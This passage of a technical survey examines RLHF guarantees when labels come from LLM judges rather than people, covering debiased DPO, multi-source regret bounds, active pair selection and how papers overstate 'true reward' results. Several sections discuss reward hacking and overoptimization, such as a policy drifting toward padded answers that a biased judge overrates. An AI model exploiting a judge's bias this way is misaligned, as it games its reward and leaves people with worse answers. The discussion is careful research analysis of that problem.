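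Developers could influence raters' beliefs about the agent's capability by telling them what it can and cannot do. Dandekar and colleagues show that simple interventions of this kind change labels. In their simulations, policies usually performed best when the assumed beliefs were closest to the theoretical ideal, and assuming a perfect agent was often a mistake. However, if labels are unlimited and noiseless and the agent can learn any policy, raters should assume that it will act optimally.

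Handling differences between raters requires information about the raters themselves. Asking each person for several comparisons can help, because one person's answers show which preferences go together. With such data, the lower bound on distortion no longer applies to every method, although it still applies to RLHF and the equilibrium policies.

Another option is to give different users different responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that takes the user's groups into account. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the earlier lower bound $D(b)$ still applies at every sample size. If members of a group largely agree, the loss is much smaller. Let $\rho$ be the average utility that a group's members lose when they all get the group's best single policy instead of their personal favourites.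 With enough data, the trained policy falls short of that best single policy by at most $(D(b)-1)\rho$. For $b=5$ and $\rho=0.02$, this is about 0.03.

They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. For each person in the training data, they generated one comparison from that person's ratings. For the worst-off group, the best fixed policy was on average 1.08 times as good as the trained one, 1.28 times as good as an equilibrium policy that treated everyone alike, and 1.12 times as good as choosing coffees uniformly at random. Training a single policy for everyone had raised average satisfaction but lowered it in several groups.

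The comparisons in this test always followed the higher rating, and the theorem guarantees nothing in that case. With Bradley-Terry noise at $b=4$, the results were similar, at 1.09 against 1.27. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the data, so groups chosen without doing so might bring smaller gains. Coffee tasting also avoids the problem of hidden errors, since people who taste a coffee are good judges of whether they like it. Patients who read a summary of their consultation are less able to judge whether it is correct, and the learner could not tell from knowing their group.

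## Bounds that include the judge's disagreement with people

A developer with a few thousand human labels and far more labels from a judge can use the human labels to estimate the judge's errors. Some theorems for this case bound regret under the human-judgment reward $h$, with an explicit term for the judge's disagreement with people. They do not account for the gap between $h$ and the intended utility $u$.

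### Why judge labels cannot correct themselves

Judges tend to favour elaborate answers, so a natural idea is to estimate this bias from the judge's own labels and remove it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show why this fails. In their model, the log-odds that the judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ are

$$\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b),$$

where $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and $c$ is the judge's bias. If every elaborate answer were better by 0.5 and the bias were smaller by 0.5, every comparison would have the same probabilities as before. The labels therefore cannot separate a judge that likes elaboration from a world in which elaborate answers are better. In 48 sets of comparisons from real judges, every value of $c$ fitted equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons did not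 help. A statistical package will still report an estimate of $c$, but the estimate comes from a prior assumption that quality is unrelated to elaboration.

An experimenter can avoid this by writing equally good terse and elaborate versions of the same content. Trusted labels also help. Xu and colleagues used them to decide whether a correction improved a given judge on a given task. With at least ten trusted items, they never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 decisions, though they can only bound the error rate at 6%.

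### Subtracting the judge's error from the DPO loss

Xia and colleagues use human labels to correct the training itself. Their debiased version of DPO starts from $N$ pairs that only the judge has labelled and a smaller set of $n$ pairs with both a human label $z$ and a judge label $\tilde z$. Let $\ell(\pi; z)$ be the ordinary DPO loss of policy $\pi$ on one pair with label $z$. The debiased loss is

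$$\hat L(\pi) = \frac1N\sum_{\text{judge only}} \ell(\pi;\tilde z_i) \;-\; \frac1n\sum_{\text{both labels}} w_i\,\big[\ell(\pi;\tilde z_i)-\ell(\pi;z_i)\big].$$

The sum on the left is the usual loss on the judge's labels. For each pair with both labels, the algorithm computes the loss once with the judge's label and once with the human's. It then subtracts the average difference, which estimates how far the judge's labels distort the loss. On average, the result equals the loss that human labels on all the pairs would have given.

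The weight $w_i$ matters when the two sets of pairs come from different policies. It is the product of two ratios, one for each response in the pair. Each ratio is the response's probability under the policy that generated the judge-only pairs divided by its probability under the policy that generated the human-labelled pairs. If the first policy is twice as likely to produce each response, the weight is 4.

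When the two labels agree, the correction is zero. When they disagree, let $m$ be the policy's implied reward for the judge's choice minus its implied reward for the human's choice. The judge's label contributes a loss of $\log(1+e^{-m})$ and the human's contributes $\log(1+e^{m})$, so the difference is $-m$. Subtracting it adds $w_i m/n$ to the loss, which pushes $m$ down with a constant gradient. A very flexible network could lower the loss without limit by making $m$ more negative on these pairs. The theorem assumes a bounded class of rewards, which rules this out, while a practical run depends on stopping early enough.

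### The regret bound and its conditions

Xia and colleagues assume that human labels follow a Bradley-Terry model whose reward $h$ the policy class can represent. Let $v$ measure the complexity of that class, and let $\nu$ be the rate at which the judge's label differs from the human label on the same pair. They also assume overlap: the starting policy's probability for every response, and the weights $w$, stay above some $\varepsilon > 0$. The shortfall in expected human reward, without the KL penalty, is then at most of order

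$$\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\Bigg[\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac vN}}_{\text{judge labels}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}}_{\text{human labels}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{\nu}\;\|\hat w - w\|}_{\text{weights}}\Bigg].$$

The comparison policy is the one DPO would find with unlimited human labels. The weights term is zero if the developer knows which policies produced the pairs.

Suppose there are 100,000 judge labels and 2,000 human labels, the weights are known, and the two kinds of label differ on 30% of pairs. Without the common factor $\sqrt v/(\beta\varepsilon)$, the judge-label term is 0.003 and the human-label term is 0.012. Training on the human labels alone would give 0.022. The judge labels therefore help, but even an unlimited number of them cannot bring the bound below 0.012. With only 20 human labels, this limit is ten times higher. With no human labels, the correction disappears and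 the method reduces to DPO on the judge's labels, which leads to the best policy for $g$.

The disagreement rate $\nu$ is a crude measure of a judge's quality because individual human labels are partly random. If $h$ has a range of 1, people choose the less popular response in any pair at least 27% of the time, so no judge can have a disagreement rate below 27%. A judge that sampled its labels independently from people's exact preference probabilities would differ from the human label at least 39% of the time, and the bound would count those differences as errors even though the judge's probabilities are correct.

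The overlap condition is far more demanding. Each long response is so improbable that $1/\varepsilon$ can exceed $10^{30}$, which makes the bound useless for deciding how many labels to buy. The condition does point to a practical weakness, because the correction covers the kinds of response that people have labelled, while training moves the policy toward other kinds. Suppose padded summaries make up one in 10,000 of the responses shown to people. A set of 2,000 human-labelled pairs then has about a 67% chance of containing none, in which case the judge's bias toward padding would go uncorrected unless the network could infer it from other pairs.

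### Estimating preference probabilities directly

A second method from Xia and colleagues does not rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption. It estimates how often people would prefer the current policy's responses to the starting policy's, using human-labelled pairs to correct the judge's estimate. If the judge's estimate is a 70% win rate, but it overstates such wins by 8 percentage points on suitably weighted human-labelled pairs, the corrected estimate is 62%. The policy is then trained to raise the corrected estimate, with a KL penalty.

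Here the weights depend on the current policy, so they grow as the policy moves away from the human-labelled responses. If the policy gives some response 100 times as often as the source of the human-labelled pairs did, one disagreement on that response can shift the estimated win rate by 5 percentage points when $n = 1{,}000$. The algorithm clips extreme weights to keep training stable, but clipping also weakens the correction where the policy has moved furthest. The theory assumes that the true weights stay within the clipping range.

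Let $P_h$ and $P_g$ be the preference probabilities of people and of the judge, and let $\pi_H$ be the policy that produced the human-labelled pairs. The shortfall in the human win rate against the starting policy is of order

$$\beta + \sqrt{v\Big(\frac1n+\frac1N\Big)} + v\Big(\frac1n+\frac1N\Big) + \Big\|\frac{\pi_H}{\hat\pi_H}-1\Big\|\cdot\big\|P_g-P_h\big\|.$$

The judge's error appears only multiplied by the error in estimating $\pi_H$, so errors of 0.2 and 0.1 contribute 0.02. If the developer knows $\pi_H$, the product is zero however biased the judge is. Human labels are still essential because the bound grows without limit as $n$ shrinks. The theorem does not cover a frozen judge with a lasting bias, because it assumes that both errors tend to zero as the data grow.

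### Tests with flipped labels and with weak judges

In most of their experiments, Xia and colleagues created the judge's labels by flipping 40% of the original labels at random, then restored the original label on 20% of the pairs. They trained plain DPO on the resulting mixture, in which 32% of labels were wrong, and an oracle version on all the original labels. The table gives win rates. The dialogue and summarization results use a low sampling temperature, which makes responses nearly deterministic. The opponents differ between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

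| Task | "Human" labels from | Judge's errors | Plain DPO | Debiased DPO | Oracle | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with positive sentiment | GPT-4o-mini | random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summarization | people | random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue | people | random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue | Qwen3-30B | those of Qwen3-1.7B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

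Random label flips are a milder error than a judge's bias towards padding, which reverses some preferences. If people prefer a response 90% of the time, randomly flipping 40% of the labels lowers this to 58%, but the same response still wins. Because the flips shrink every difference in reward without reversing any, plain DPO might have recovered part of the loss with a smaller KL penalty.

In the last row of the table, a small model was the judge and a larger model stood in for the human. They agreed on 62% of pairs, close to the 60% agreement that random flips produce. Yet debiasing closed only 60% of the gap, compared with 92% in the other dialogue experiment. This fits the expectation that systematic errors are harder to correct than random ones at the same rate of disagreement, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments also used different response pairs and different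 models to score the results.

Neither baseline was a policy trained on the 20% of trusted labels alone. The experiments therefore show that correcting the judge's labels works better than mixing them in uncorrected, but they don't show whether adding the judge's labels works better than using the trusted labels alone. A sentiment classifier or a language model produced the final scores, even where people had supplied the training labels.

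When Xia and colleagues tested their second method on summaries, they switched Qwen3-30B to the role of the flawed judge and used gpt-oss-20b in place of the human. Debiasing raised the win rate from 77.6% to 79.0%, and giving the trusted labels extra weight raised it to 82.4%, compared with 84.3% for the oracle. Debiasing moves a policy towards whichever source the experimenter trusts, so if that source is another model, the bound guarantees fidelity to that model.

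### Several imperfect sources in online training

Online learners often combine labels from several judges or groups of raters. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study $K$ rounds in which $M$ sources compare the current policy's output with the starting policy's. An ideal labeller would prefer the current policy's output with probability $p_k$ in round $k$, while source $m$ prefers it with probability $p_k^m$. Each source has a deviation budget $\omega$:

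$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|p_k^m - p_k\big| \le \omega.$$

Regret is the total shortfall, over all rounds, in the ideal labeller's preference for the policy. In the simplest case, where the learner doesn't have to explore an unknown environment, the algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{K/M}+\omega$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of features. Adding sources averages out random noise but doesn't reduce $\omega$.

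No algorithm can do much better, because regret of order $\max\{\sqrt{K/M},\,\omega\}$ is unavoidable in the worst case. The proof for $\omega$ uses two worlds with the same two actions, which differ in which action is better. In each world, the ideal labeller prefers the better action by a margin of $\omega/K$, but every source chooses between the two with equal probability, which stays within the budget. Because the labels are the same in both worlds, any algorithm has expected regret of at least about $\omega/2$ in one of them.

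Ignoring the deviations can increase regret far more. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a learner that pools all labels as if they were unbiased has regret of order $\min\{\omega\sqrt K,\,K\}$. With $K = 10{,}000$ rounds, four sources and a budget of $\omega = 50$, their algorithm's regret bound is about 100, or 0.01 per round, while the pooling learner's regret is about 5,000, or 0.5 per round, up to constants and logarithms. Pooling fails because the learner keeps acting on a biased estimate to which it assigns high confidence. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons for which its estimates were very uncertain, because biased labels do the most damage there.

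The budget $\omega$ must hold for every sequence of policies the learner might use. If a frozen judge misjudges one kind of response by 5 percentage points, a policy that keeps giving such responses uses 0.05 of the budget per round. The budget then has to grow in proportion to $K$, and the guarantee no longer makes the average regret vanish. The favourable case therefore requires judges whose errors shrink towards zero during training. The learner also needs an upper limit on $\omega$ in advance. If that limit is too low, the guarantee fails, and the algorithm has no trusted labels to detect this.

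### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer can also choose pairs that reveal more about people's preferences and less about the judge's biases. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) select the pairs that the judge labels and use a separate sample of human labels as an anchor. They warn that selection can undo an earlier calibration, because a judge's errors may cancel out over ordinary pairs but not once an algorithm favours certain kinds of pair.

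Their model writes the judge's log-odds as the human log-odds plus a weighted sum of bias features such as length. Let $A$ be the information that the chosen pairs seem to carry about the human reward, $D$ the information about the judge's bias, and $C$ the overlap between the two. The information about the human reward that remains after allowing for the bias is

$$A - C\,D^{-1}C^{\top}.$$

With a single reward feature and a single bias feature, if $A = D = 10$ and $C = 8$, the remaining information is 3.6. Using $A$ alone to design the comparisons would overstate their precision almost threefold. Du and colleagues choose pairs that maximize the remaining information, giving more weight to errors that would change the policy. For small departures from a known starting point, they prove a lower bound on the KL-regularized regret under the human reward and give an estimator that attains it.

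The result assumes that the bias features are correct. If the developer learns them from $m$ earlier pairs with both human and judge labels, the regret has an additional term proportional to $1/m$, which can cancel the design's advantage. In a simulation with 960 new judge labels and 960 human labels, the design did worse than the simpler alternative when $m$ was small, about equally well at $m = 960$, and better at $m = 1920$.

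On Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between chatbot answers, the design reduced average regret by 29.1% compared with a design that ignores the overlap. Regret here is measured against a reward fitted to other human votes. Accuracy on unseen votes rose only from 58.21% to 58.27%. The method also relied on 8,575 earlier comparisons with both kinds of label, which the budgets of 32 to 512 new human labels don't include. Du and colleagues gave every design the same earlier data, so the comparison between designs is fair, but the method needs many more human labels in total than those budgets.

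### Bounds without a term for the judge

Some bounds use similar language but compare the learned reward only with the assumed true one. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse what happens when a policy moves away from the responses on which its reward model trained. Their bound on the gap between a policy's measured score and its true objective adds up sampling error, an error from clipping the KL penalty, and a reward-shift error of at most

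$$\sqrt{C}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{train}}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]},$$

where $C$ is a coverage coefficient that also accounts for changes in the prompts. "Shift" refers to the responses and prompts, and $r^*$ stays fixed. If a judge $g$ plays $r^*$, every term can be small while $g$ is far from $h$.

If the rewards share a scale and a zero point, the root-mean-square error of $\hat r$ against $h$ is at most its error against $g$ plus the error of $g$ against $h$, which is the missing term. With $C = 4$ and errors of 0.02 and 0.15, adding that term raises the reward-shift bound from 0.04 to 0.34.

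*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) uses preference labels from a general population and from a protected group whose welfare must not fall below a threshold. The error terms measure how well the learner estimates each source's reward, so replacing the protected group with a model that imitates it would leave every formula unchanged. Latham and Moharrami do note that if the assumed form of the reward is wrong, the resulting error may not vanish with more preference data.

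A guarantee about a judge's bias may involve no comparison with people's judgments. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) add calibrated noise to a judge's scores so that a change in formatting, for instance, rarely moves them by more than a set amount. Their "ideal judgment" is the one the same judge would have made without the unwanted influence. They state that it need not be correct, so even a judge that gave every response the same score would easily satisfy the guarantee.

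Robust methods instead allow for a range of possible errors. According to Shi and colleagues, reward-robust RLHF seeks objectives that remain stable when the reward model is wrong, and distributionally robust RLHF guards against a change in prompts or tasks between training and use. Distributional robustness protects a policy when it receives new questions, but it does not change the judge's standards.

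Robustness to reward errors can reach $h$ if the set of possible rewards contains it. The policy then does at least as well under $h$ as its worst case over the set. The shape of the set matters. If it contains every reward within 0.1 of $\hat r$ on every response, the worst case lowers each policy's expected reward by exactly 0.1, and the best policy is the same as before. If the set instead limits the root-mean-square error on the starting policy's responses to $\varepsilon$, the worst case for a policy $\pi$ is

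$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r] - \varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi},$$

which penalizes moves away from the starting policy, much like a χ² penalty. Either way, the radius has to cover the distance from $\hat r$ to $h$. A developer who sets it by checking $\hat r$ against more labels from the judge will get a radius that covers only the distance to $g$.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Measuring the judge's disagreement takes human labels, and so does evaluating the final policy. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much a judge can reduce the number of labels needed. In their setting, the model's answers are right or wrong, and a small sample with true scores is available along with any number of judge scores. Their estimator corrects the judge's average score by the average difference between true and judge scores, which is the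 same idea as the debiased DPO loss.

If $\rho$ is the correlation between the true score and the judge's score, the best possible correction with unlimited judge scores is worth as much as multiplying the number of true scores by

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Dorner and colleagues prove that this factor is at most 2 whenever the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. For example, if the model and the judge each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, with independent errors, the judge's raw scores give an estimated accuracy of 82% for the model. The correction removes this bias, but the factor is only 1.64, so the evaluator needs about 610 true scores instead of 1,000. In experiments on two benchmarks, savings above a factor of 2 were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

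Even a judge with high agreement needs correction. A judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time can misestimate a model's score by up to 15 percentage points in either direction, so without correction it reliably ranks only models that differ by more than 30 points. It can even reverse a ranking. If several yes-or-no classifiers are right wherever the judge is right, the better ones disagree with the judge on more of its mistakes and so receive lower scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction that suits one model may not suit another.

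The same formula applies to win rates. Suppose a judge agrees with individual human labels on 70% of pairs, about as often as two people agree with each other, and the judge's labels and the human labels each split evenly. The correlation is then 0.4, and the factor is 1.19. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from 50% would take about 4,100 human comparisons with the judge, compared with about 4,900 without it.

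## Which claims reach people, and how to word the others

Papers on RLHF report several kinds of result in nearly the same words, but only some concern human judgment. The table gives the strongest sentence each kind supports and an overstatement that is easy to make.

| Result | Strongest true sentence | Common overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Regret theorem applied to human labels | If the raters' labels meet the theorem's premises, then with high probability the policy is at most $\varepsilon$ worse under the raters' reward $h$ than a policy the data cover well. | The method is guaranteed to give people what they want. |
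| The same theorem applied to a judge's labels | If the judge's labels meet the premises, the same bound holds under the judge's reward $g$. | The method is provably aligned with human preferences. |
| Worst-case lower bound | For every algorithm, at least one problem of the stated kind leads to regret of at least this size. | RLHF will fail in practice. |
| Ranking of algorithms by one judge | In these runs, the judge scored the responses of method A higher than those of method B. | Method A is better aligned than method B. |
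| Overoptimization curve measured by a gold model | The gold model's score rose and then fell while the learned reward kept rising. | People end up liking the responses less. |

A theorem applied to human labels supports claims about people, but only claims about $h$, and nobody can check all its premises for real raters. The bounds that use human labels to correct a judge also support claims about $h$, under further premises.

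A lower bound limits what anyone can guarantee, but it doesn't predict what will happen on a given dataset. For example, Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough for any offline guarantee when preferences can be cyclic. They also give a self-play version of χPO that does have a guarantee, as long as the data cover a nearly unbeatable opponent for whatever policy the algorithm returns, so offline learning from such preferences is not hopeless. Shi and colleagues write that pooling imperfect labels "can incur suboptimal regret", and "can" is the right word because their proof uses a one-step problem built for the purpose. How often real labels resemble that problem is an empirical question.

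Comparing two methods at a different point in training can reverse their ranking, even under the same judge. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares methods by the highest gold reward they reach during training, and by this measure a standard robust method did worse than ordinary RLHF. In one experiment by Raychev and colleagues, a policy trained with a specially trained reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803, higher than a policy trained with the off-the-shelf version of the judge ever reached. By step 460 it had dropped to 501, below the other policy's 542.

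The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) overstates what the gold-model curve shows in a figure caption but describes it accurately in the main text. The caption cites Gao and colleagues and describes "true preference" as levelling off or falling as optimization continues. The main text describes the fall as one under a stronger or gold-standard reward model, and it recommends testing the final system with held-out human judgments. The caption may well be right about people, but the experiment it cites did not collect human judgments. The peak of a gold curve is also not a safe place to stop training, since human ratings could peak earlier or later.

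### A standard form for claims

A claim about a trained policy can follow this pattern:

> Labels came from [source] and final scores from [source]. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's expected reward under $g$ is at most $\varepsilon$ below that of [comparison policy], whose coverage coefficient is $C$. The transfer term from $g$ to [$h$ or $u$] is [measured, assumed or unknown].

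Here $g$ is the reward behind the labels. If people supplied the labels, $h$ replaces $g$ and only the step to $u$ remains. If the labels and the scores come from different sources, the bound applies only to the labeller's reward. For most experiments with language models, the accurate entry for $\varepsilon$ is "not computed", because nobody knows the constants or the coverage coefficient.

"Measured" means that people rated responses from both the trained policy and the comparison policy, on the same scale as the judge. If the difference between the human rating and the judge's score has a standard deviation of 0.3 across responses, then with 400 rated responses from each policy, the 95% interval for the transfer term is about ±0.04. These ratings also give the shortfall under $h$ without any theorem, but the separate terms are still useful because they show whether more labels from the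 judge would help.

"Assumed" requires a stated assumption, such as a limit on how far the judge can differ from people on any response. If nobody has measured the term or will defend such an assumption, the entry is "unknown". A judge's agreement rate on a public benchmark doesn't count as a measurement, because the benchmark's responses came from other models or from people.

### Why the trained policy's responses matter

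Developers often compare a judge's scores with people's ratings before training, using responses from the starting policy or an existing dataset. Suppose the judge overrates padded answers by 0.4 and scores everything else correctly. Padded answers make up one in 10,000 of the starting policy's responses and 90% of the trained policy's. The judge's average error then rises from 0.00004 to 0.36, and its scores overstate the benefit of training by nearly 0.36. A sample of 1,000 responses from the starting policy has about a 90% chance of containing no padded answers. A sample of 20 responses from the trained policy would contain about 18.

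People still need to rate the starting policy's responses as a baseline. An equal error on every response causes no regret, and people can't tell such an error from a harmful one by rating only the trained policy's responses. If the comparison policy is not the starting policy, they need to rate the comparison policy's responses too.

Gao and colleagues describe how such errors can arise in a learned reward. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may keep favouring length where it no longer helps. In other experiments, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better. A judge validated only on ordinary answers could make the same mistake. Raychev and colleagues state that their gold model's agreement with readers' votes applies to human-written stories, and they treat agreement on a policy's stories as a separate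 measurement.

### Published claims in the standard form

Some papers already state the limit. In their abstract, Raychev and colleagues call their main ranking "conditional on its learned reference". *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes its set-up as "simulating the true reward" with a larger gold model. It also names GPT-4.1 Nano as the gold model for the larger policies, so readers can see that results for different policy sizes may refer to different "true" rewards.

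Huang and colleagues call χPO the first practical, general-purpose algorithm for offline alignment "with provable robustness to overoptimization". They also define the phrase, as a guarantee with single-policy coverage. In the standard form, the claim could read:

If a Bradley-Terry labeller compares $n$ pairs drawn from the starting policy, and the theorem's other assumptions hold, χPO's regret under the labeller's reward shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ against any policy that the starting policy covers well. In the experiment, people labelled summaries and GPT-4o scored the policies. The transfer terms from the labellers' reward to GPT-4o's preferences and to the usefulness of the summaries are unknown.

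The longer version also keeps readers from assuming that a method robust to overoptimization never gets worse with more training. At $\beta = 0.05$, χPO's win rate fell from 56.5% after one pass through the data to 48.0% after four. DPO's fell further, so χPO was more robust in this comparison. The theorem does not rule out such a fall, because it bounds only the shortfall of the policy that best fits the labels and does not cover how quality changes during training.

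The abstract of Xiong and colleagues refers to a "real-world alignment experiment". Many theory papers test their algorithms only on small artificial problems, and by that standard the phrase is fair, because the experiment trained a real language model on prompts from real conversations. However, the paper also describes 52,000 labels as a budget of "online human feedback", although UltraRM supplied them all. Later, Xiong and colleagues refer to the same experiment as a "simulation study", which is more accurate. A reworded claim could be:

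In a simulation with a 3-billion-parameter language model, UltraRM-13B supplied the preference labels and the main scores. With the same number of labels, the hybrid method scored higher than DPO, and GPT-4 also preferred its answers on a sample of 100 prompts. The paper does not compute a regret bound for this run, and the transfer term from UltraRM's reward to human judgment is unknown.

A larger experiment used the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, on which GPT-4 is the judge. The benchmark's length-corrected scores reportedly have a correlation of 0.98 with human annotators. This is good evidence that it can rank ordinary chatbots, but weaker evidence about a policy trained against a model that may share GPT-4's preferences. The correlation also doesn't measure the transfer term for that policy.

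*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, an algorithm that trains several DPO policies on separate parts of the data and gives a response a high probability only if all of them do. Unlike χPO, it does not need to know which policy produced the labelled responses. According to the abstract, the theory is "corroborated by a convincing practical performance".

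The abstract states that the theorem is for the tabular setting, where the algorithm learns a separate probability for each of finitely many prompts and responses, but not who supplied the labels or judged the results. The training data was UltraFeedback, whose labels are based on GPT-4's scores, and the final test was AlpacaEval 2. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO at its best epoch won 76.1% of comparisons with the starting policy, versus 70.7% for χPO.

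The theorem and the experiment are also further apart than "corroborated" suggests. The theorem calls for

$$L = \left\lceil \tfrac72 \log\frac{|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2}{\delta} \right\rceil$$

policies in the ensemble, where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of prompts and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of possible responses. Even with one prompt, two responses and a 5% failure probability, this is 16. In the experiments, two or three policies were enough, and with two of the models larger ensembles did worse. The bound on regret also grows with the number of responses. With 100 prompts, 1,000 possible responses to each, a reward range of 1, a coverage coefficient of 4 and a target error of 0.1, it calls for more than 100 billion comparisons, ignoring constants and most logarithmic factors. Barla and colleagues name the extension beyond the tabular setting as the most important open problem. A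 more exact summary would be:

> With finitely many prompts and responses, PEPO's regret under the reward behind the labels depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy, not every other policy, even if the source of the responses is unknown. In experiments where the labels were based on GPT-4's scores and a language model judged the results, PEPO's win rate against the starting policy levelled off during training, while DPO's fell. These experiments used smaller ensembles than the theorem requires. The transfer term to human judgment is unknown.

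### "True reward" as a term of art

A theorist could object that this rewording is unnecessary because readers of these papers know that "true reward" is a technical term for the function that generates the labels, much as statisticians speak of the true parameter of a model they know to be approximate. The theorems also hold for any labeller that meets their assumptions, so naming a particular one would make them seem narrower than they are.

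Much of this defence is right. Inside a theorem and its proof, $r^*$ has an exact definition, and further qualifications would only get in the way. In some tasks, such as maths problems with known answers, an automatic check can closely match what people want. The defence also holds for a developer who wants a small model to reproduce a large judge's preferences.

The generality of the theorems is a weaker defence. A theorem that holds for every Bradley-Terry labeller also holds for one with bad judgment, so the proof is no evidence that the labeller's judgment is good. Li and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own result, warning that if the training data contains societal biases, the stability that lets a policy generalize will also carry those biases into the deployed model.

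The convention does not test whether people would agree with the labeller about the responses that training produces. This is easy to overlook when a term has both a technical and an everyday meaning. Barla and colleagues introduce over-optimization as a failure to improve the quality of a model's responses, and they describe that quality as "what really matters". They then call single-policy coverage the "theoretical certificate" of robustness to over-optimization, although the certificate concerns only the reward behind the labels.

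Specialists can be misled too. Xiong and colleagues write that a ground-truth reward, whether "human, or a very large model", stays reliable when a policy moves far from its starting point, citing an experiment by Gao and colleagues. That experiment defined the gold model's score as the truth, so it could not show whether the gold model itself became unreliable.

Many readers can miss even a careful disclosure if it is far from the claim. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) uses a benchmark of 54 code directories. Senior engineers scored 15 of them, and a model scored the other 39 after it was tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average. Wahi explains this in the data section and declines to call the scores "expert human labels" there. But the list of contributions in the introduction uses that phrase for the same benchmark, so someone who read only the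 introduction would not learn that a model had supplied 72% of the labels.
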